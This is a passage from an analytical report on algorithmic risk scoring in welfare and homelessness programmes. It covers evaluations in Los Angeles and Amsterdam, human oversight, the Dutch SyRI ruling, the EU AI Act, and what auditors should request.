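Whether the programme prevents homelessness is still unknown. The early study followed 1,620 people whom staff tried to contact in 2022 and early 2023. Only 335 enrolled, and Blackwell and colleagues compared them with the rest over 18 months, adjusting for differences in their records:

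| Outcome within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled, adjusted | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | −71% |
| Any recorded homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | −14%, not statistically significant |
| Arrested and booked into jail | 8.1% | 13.9% | −42% |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% | −43% |

The 71% drop amounts to 4.4 percentage points. If the programme caused all of it, the county spent roughly $270,000 for each person it kept out of shelters and outreach, though the money may have done other good. But the programme may not have caused the drop. The people who enrolled had already had fewer arrests and crises, and an eviction in progress may have kept staff from reaching some of the others. Blackwell and colleagues call the result an association. The head of the research lab behind the model told LAist that 90% of people complete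 the programme and are still housed. That is weak evidence too, because about 75% should still be housed after 18 months without any help.

A randomised trial of LA County's Homelessness Prevention Unit began in February 2023 and should show in 2027 whether the unit prevents homelessness. California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* still lists the work as ongoing. The lab also built the model, so the evaluation isn't fully independent, but a published trial with a control group is much harder to distort than a count of savings.

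Dedyaev argues that the county's system never turned punitive mainly because the county chose to absorb the cost of errors. He gives three other reasons: staff use the score as an input to their own decision, no law ties anyone's entitlements to it, and researchers keep evaluating it. His explanation is plausible, because a programme that can't sanction anyone has no easy way to raise money from false positives. But as far as anyone has shown, Los Angeles was never told to recover a fixed sum, so it hasn't tested whether these safeguards would survive a savings target. A county under pressure could also save money by offering help to fewer people.

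For agencies that must stop wrong payments, the nearest equivalent is to keep paying until they have proved that a payment is wrong. The month HMRC gives claimants to reply is a partial version of this, but the claimant still has to supply the proof.

### Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid the mistakes of Rotterdam and the Dutch tax authority. Its Smart Check system scored new welfare applications and flagged some for a closer look. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while still catching the applications with problems. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw gained access to the project and published its history in June 2025.

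The city designed the model with unusual care. It chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to the score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. The city paid outside consultants to examine the model. It also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

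In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The city's team then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others to even out the errors between groups. This largely worked on the old data.

Then the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers did, although the city wanted it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The model was also biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women, who were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Reweighting can balance the errors only for the people in the training data, and the new applicants were evidently different. Chance may also have contributed, because the numbers were small.

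The city abandoned Smart Check in late 2023, after a pilot showed that good intentions and technical repairs hadn't made the model useful. The city had compared the model with its own caseworkers on live cases and looked at errors by group, and the alderman in charge was willing to stop even after spending hundreds of thousands of euros. It probably helped that nobody had put Smart Check's savings in a budget. HMRC, by contrast, kept its forecast even after it had changed the process it had piloted.

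### Human review and legal duties

Governments often promise that a person will make the final decision. In a 2022 survey, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise can make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show in advance that their reviewers can catch errors.

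The benefit cases support him. HMRC told its auditor that it didn't automate decisions to suspend Child Benefit, since staff took part in each one. But staff suspended thousands of correct claims because they acted before anyone checked the payroll records. In Michigan, reviewers reversed nearly half of the fraud findings that staff had helped to make.

Human review can work when the reviewer has information the model lacks. Allegheny County's child welfare tool scores reports of possible abuse or neglect, and a screener who has heard the caller's account decides whether to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. They found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Dedyaev counts the county's published override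 data as evidence that human oversight there is real. If an agency reports no overrides, its reviewers probably aren't checking the scores, since a perfect model is less likely.

Courts can stop a system when officials won't stop it themselves. SyRI was a Dutch system that linked records from several government bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, and the government didn't appeal. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check whether the intrusion was justified.

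The ruling applied to one law, and Rotterdam went on scoring its welfare recipients until 2021. The court examined secrecy and privacy but not savings targets. An agency could meet the court's objections by publishing the model and still lower the threshold every time it fell short of a savings target. Publishing the French family benefit code has a similar limit, since the code shows which label the fund chose but not why.

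The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk AI that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. Before using such a system, public bodies will have to assess its effects on people's rights, and they will have to assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use, public bodies have until August 2030, unless they significantly change the design before then.

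Even then, the Act would miss some of the worst cases on record. It doesn't cover software that only applies rules written by people, so a European scheme like Robodebt could fall outside it. It also doesn't require an agency to disclose a savings target or explain how the target affected the threshold, so an auditor would have to ask for that information.

### What an auditor should ask for

These documents are the most likely to reveal a target inside a model:

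- The costing behind the savings forecast, including the number of checks and the staff it assumes. Australia's relied on 866,857 mismatches, far too many for officers to review.
- The agreement that pays for the checks. In the Netherlands it showed that the Benefits department had to earn back €25 million a year.
- Every draft of the advice to ministers. Comparing drafts revealed that an Australian official had removed all mention of income averaging.
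- A list of changes between the pilot and the rollout, with the risk assessment for each. HMRC had no formal assessment of what would happen to claimants when it moved the payroll check.
- The definition of the label, with a sample of the cases behind it. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" cases turned out to include honest mistakes.
- The thresholds that officials tried and rejected. Philadelphia's records show that a shortage of officers ended the ten-to-one ratio.
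- The case data behind any claim of prevented fraud. New York couldn't document its $36 billion.
- The reasons for overturned decisions. Michigan's list showed that the main cause was averaging wages over a quarter.
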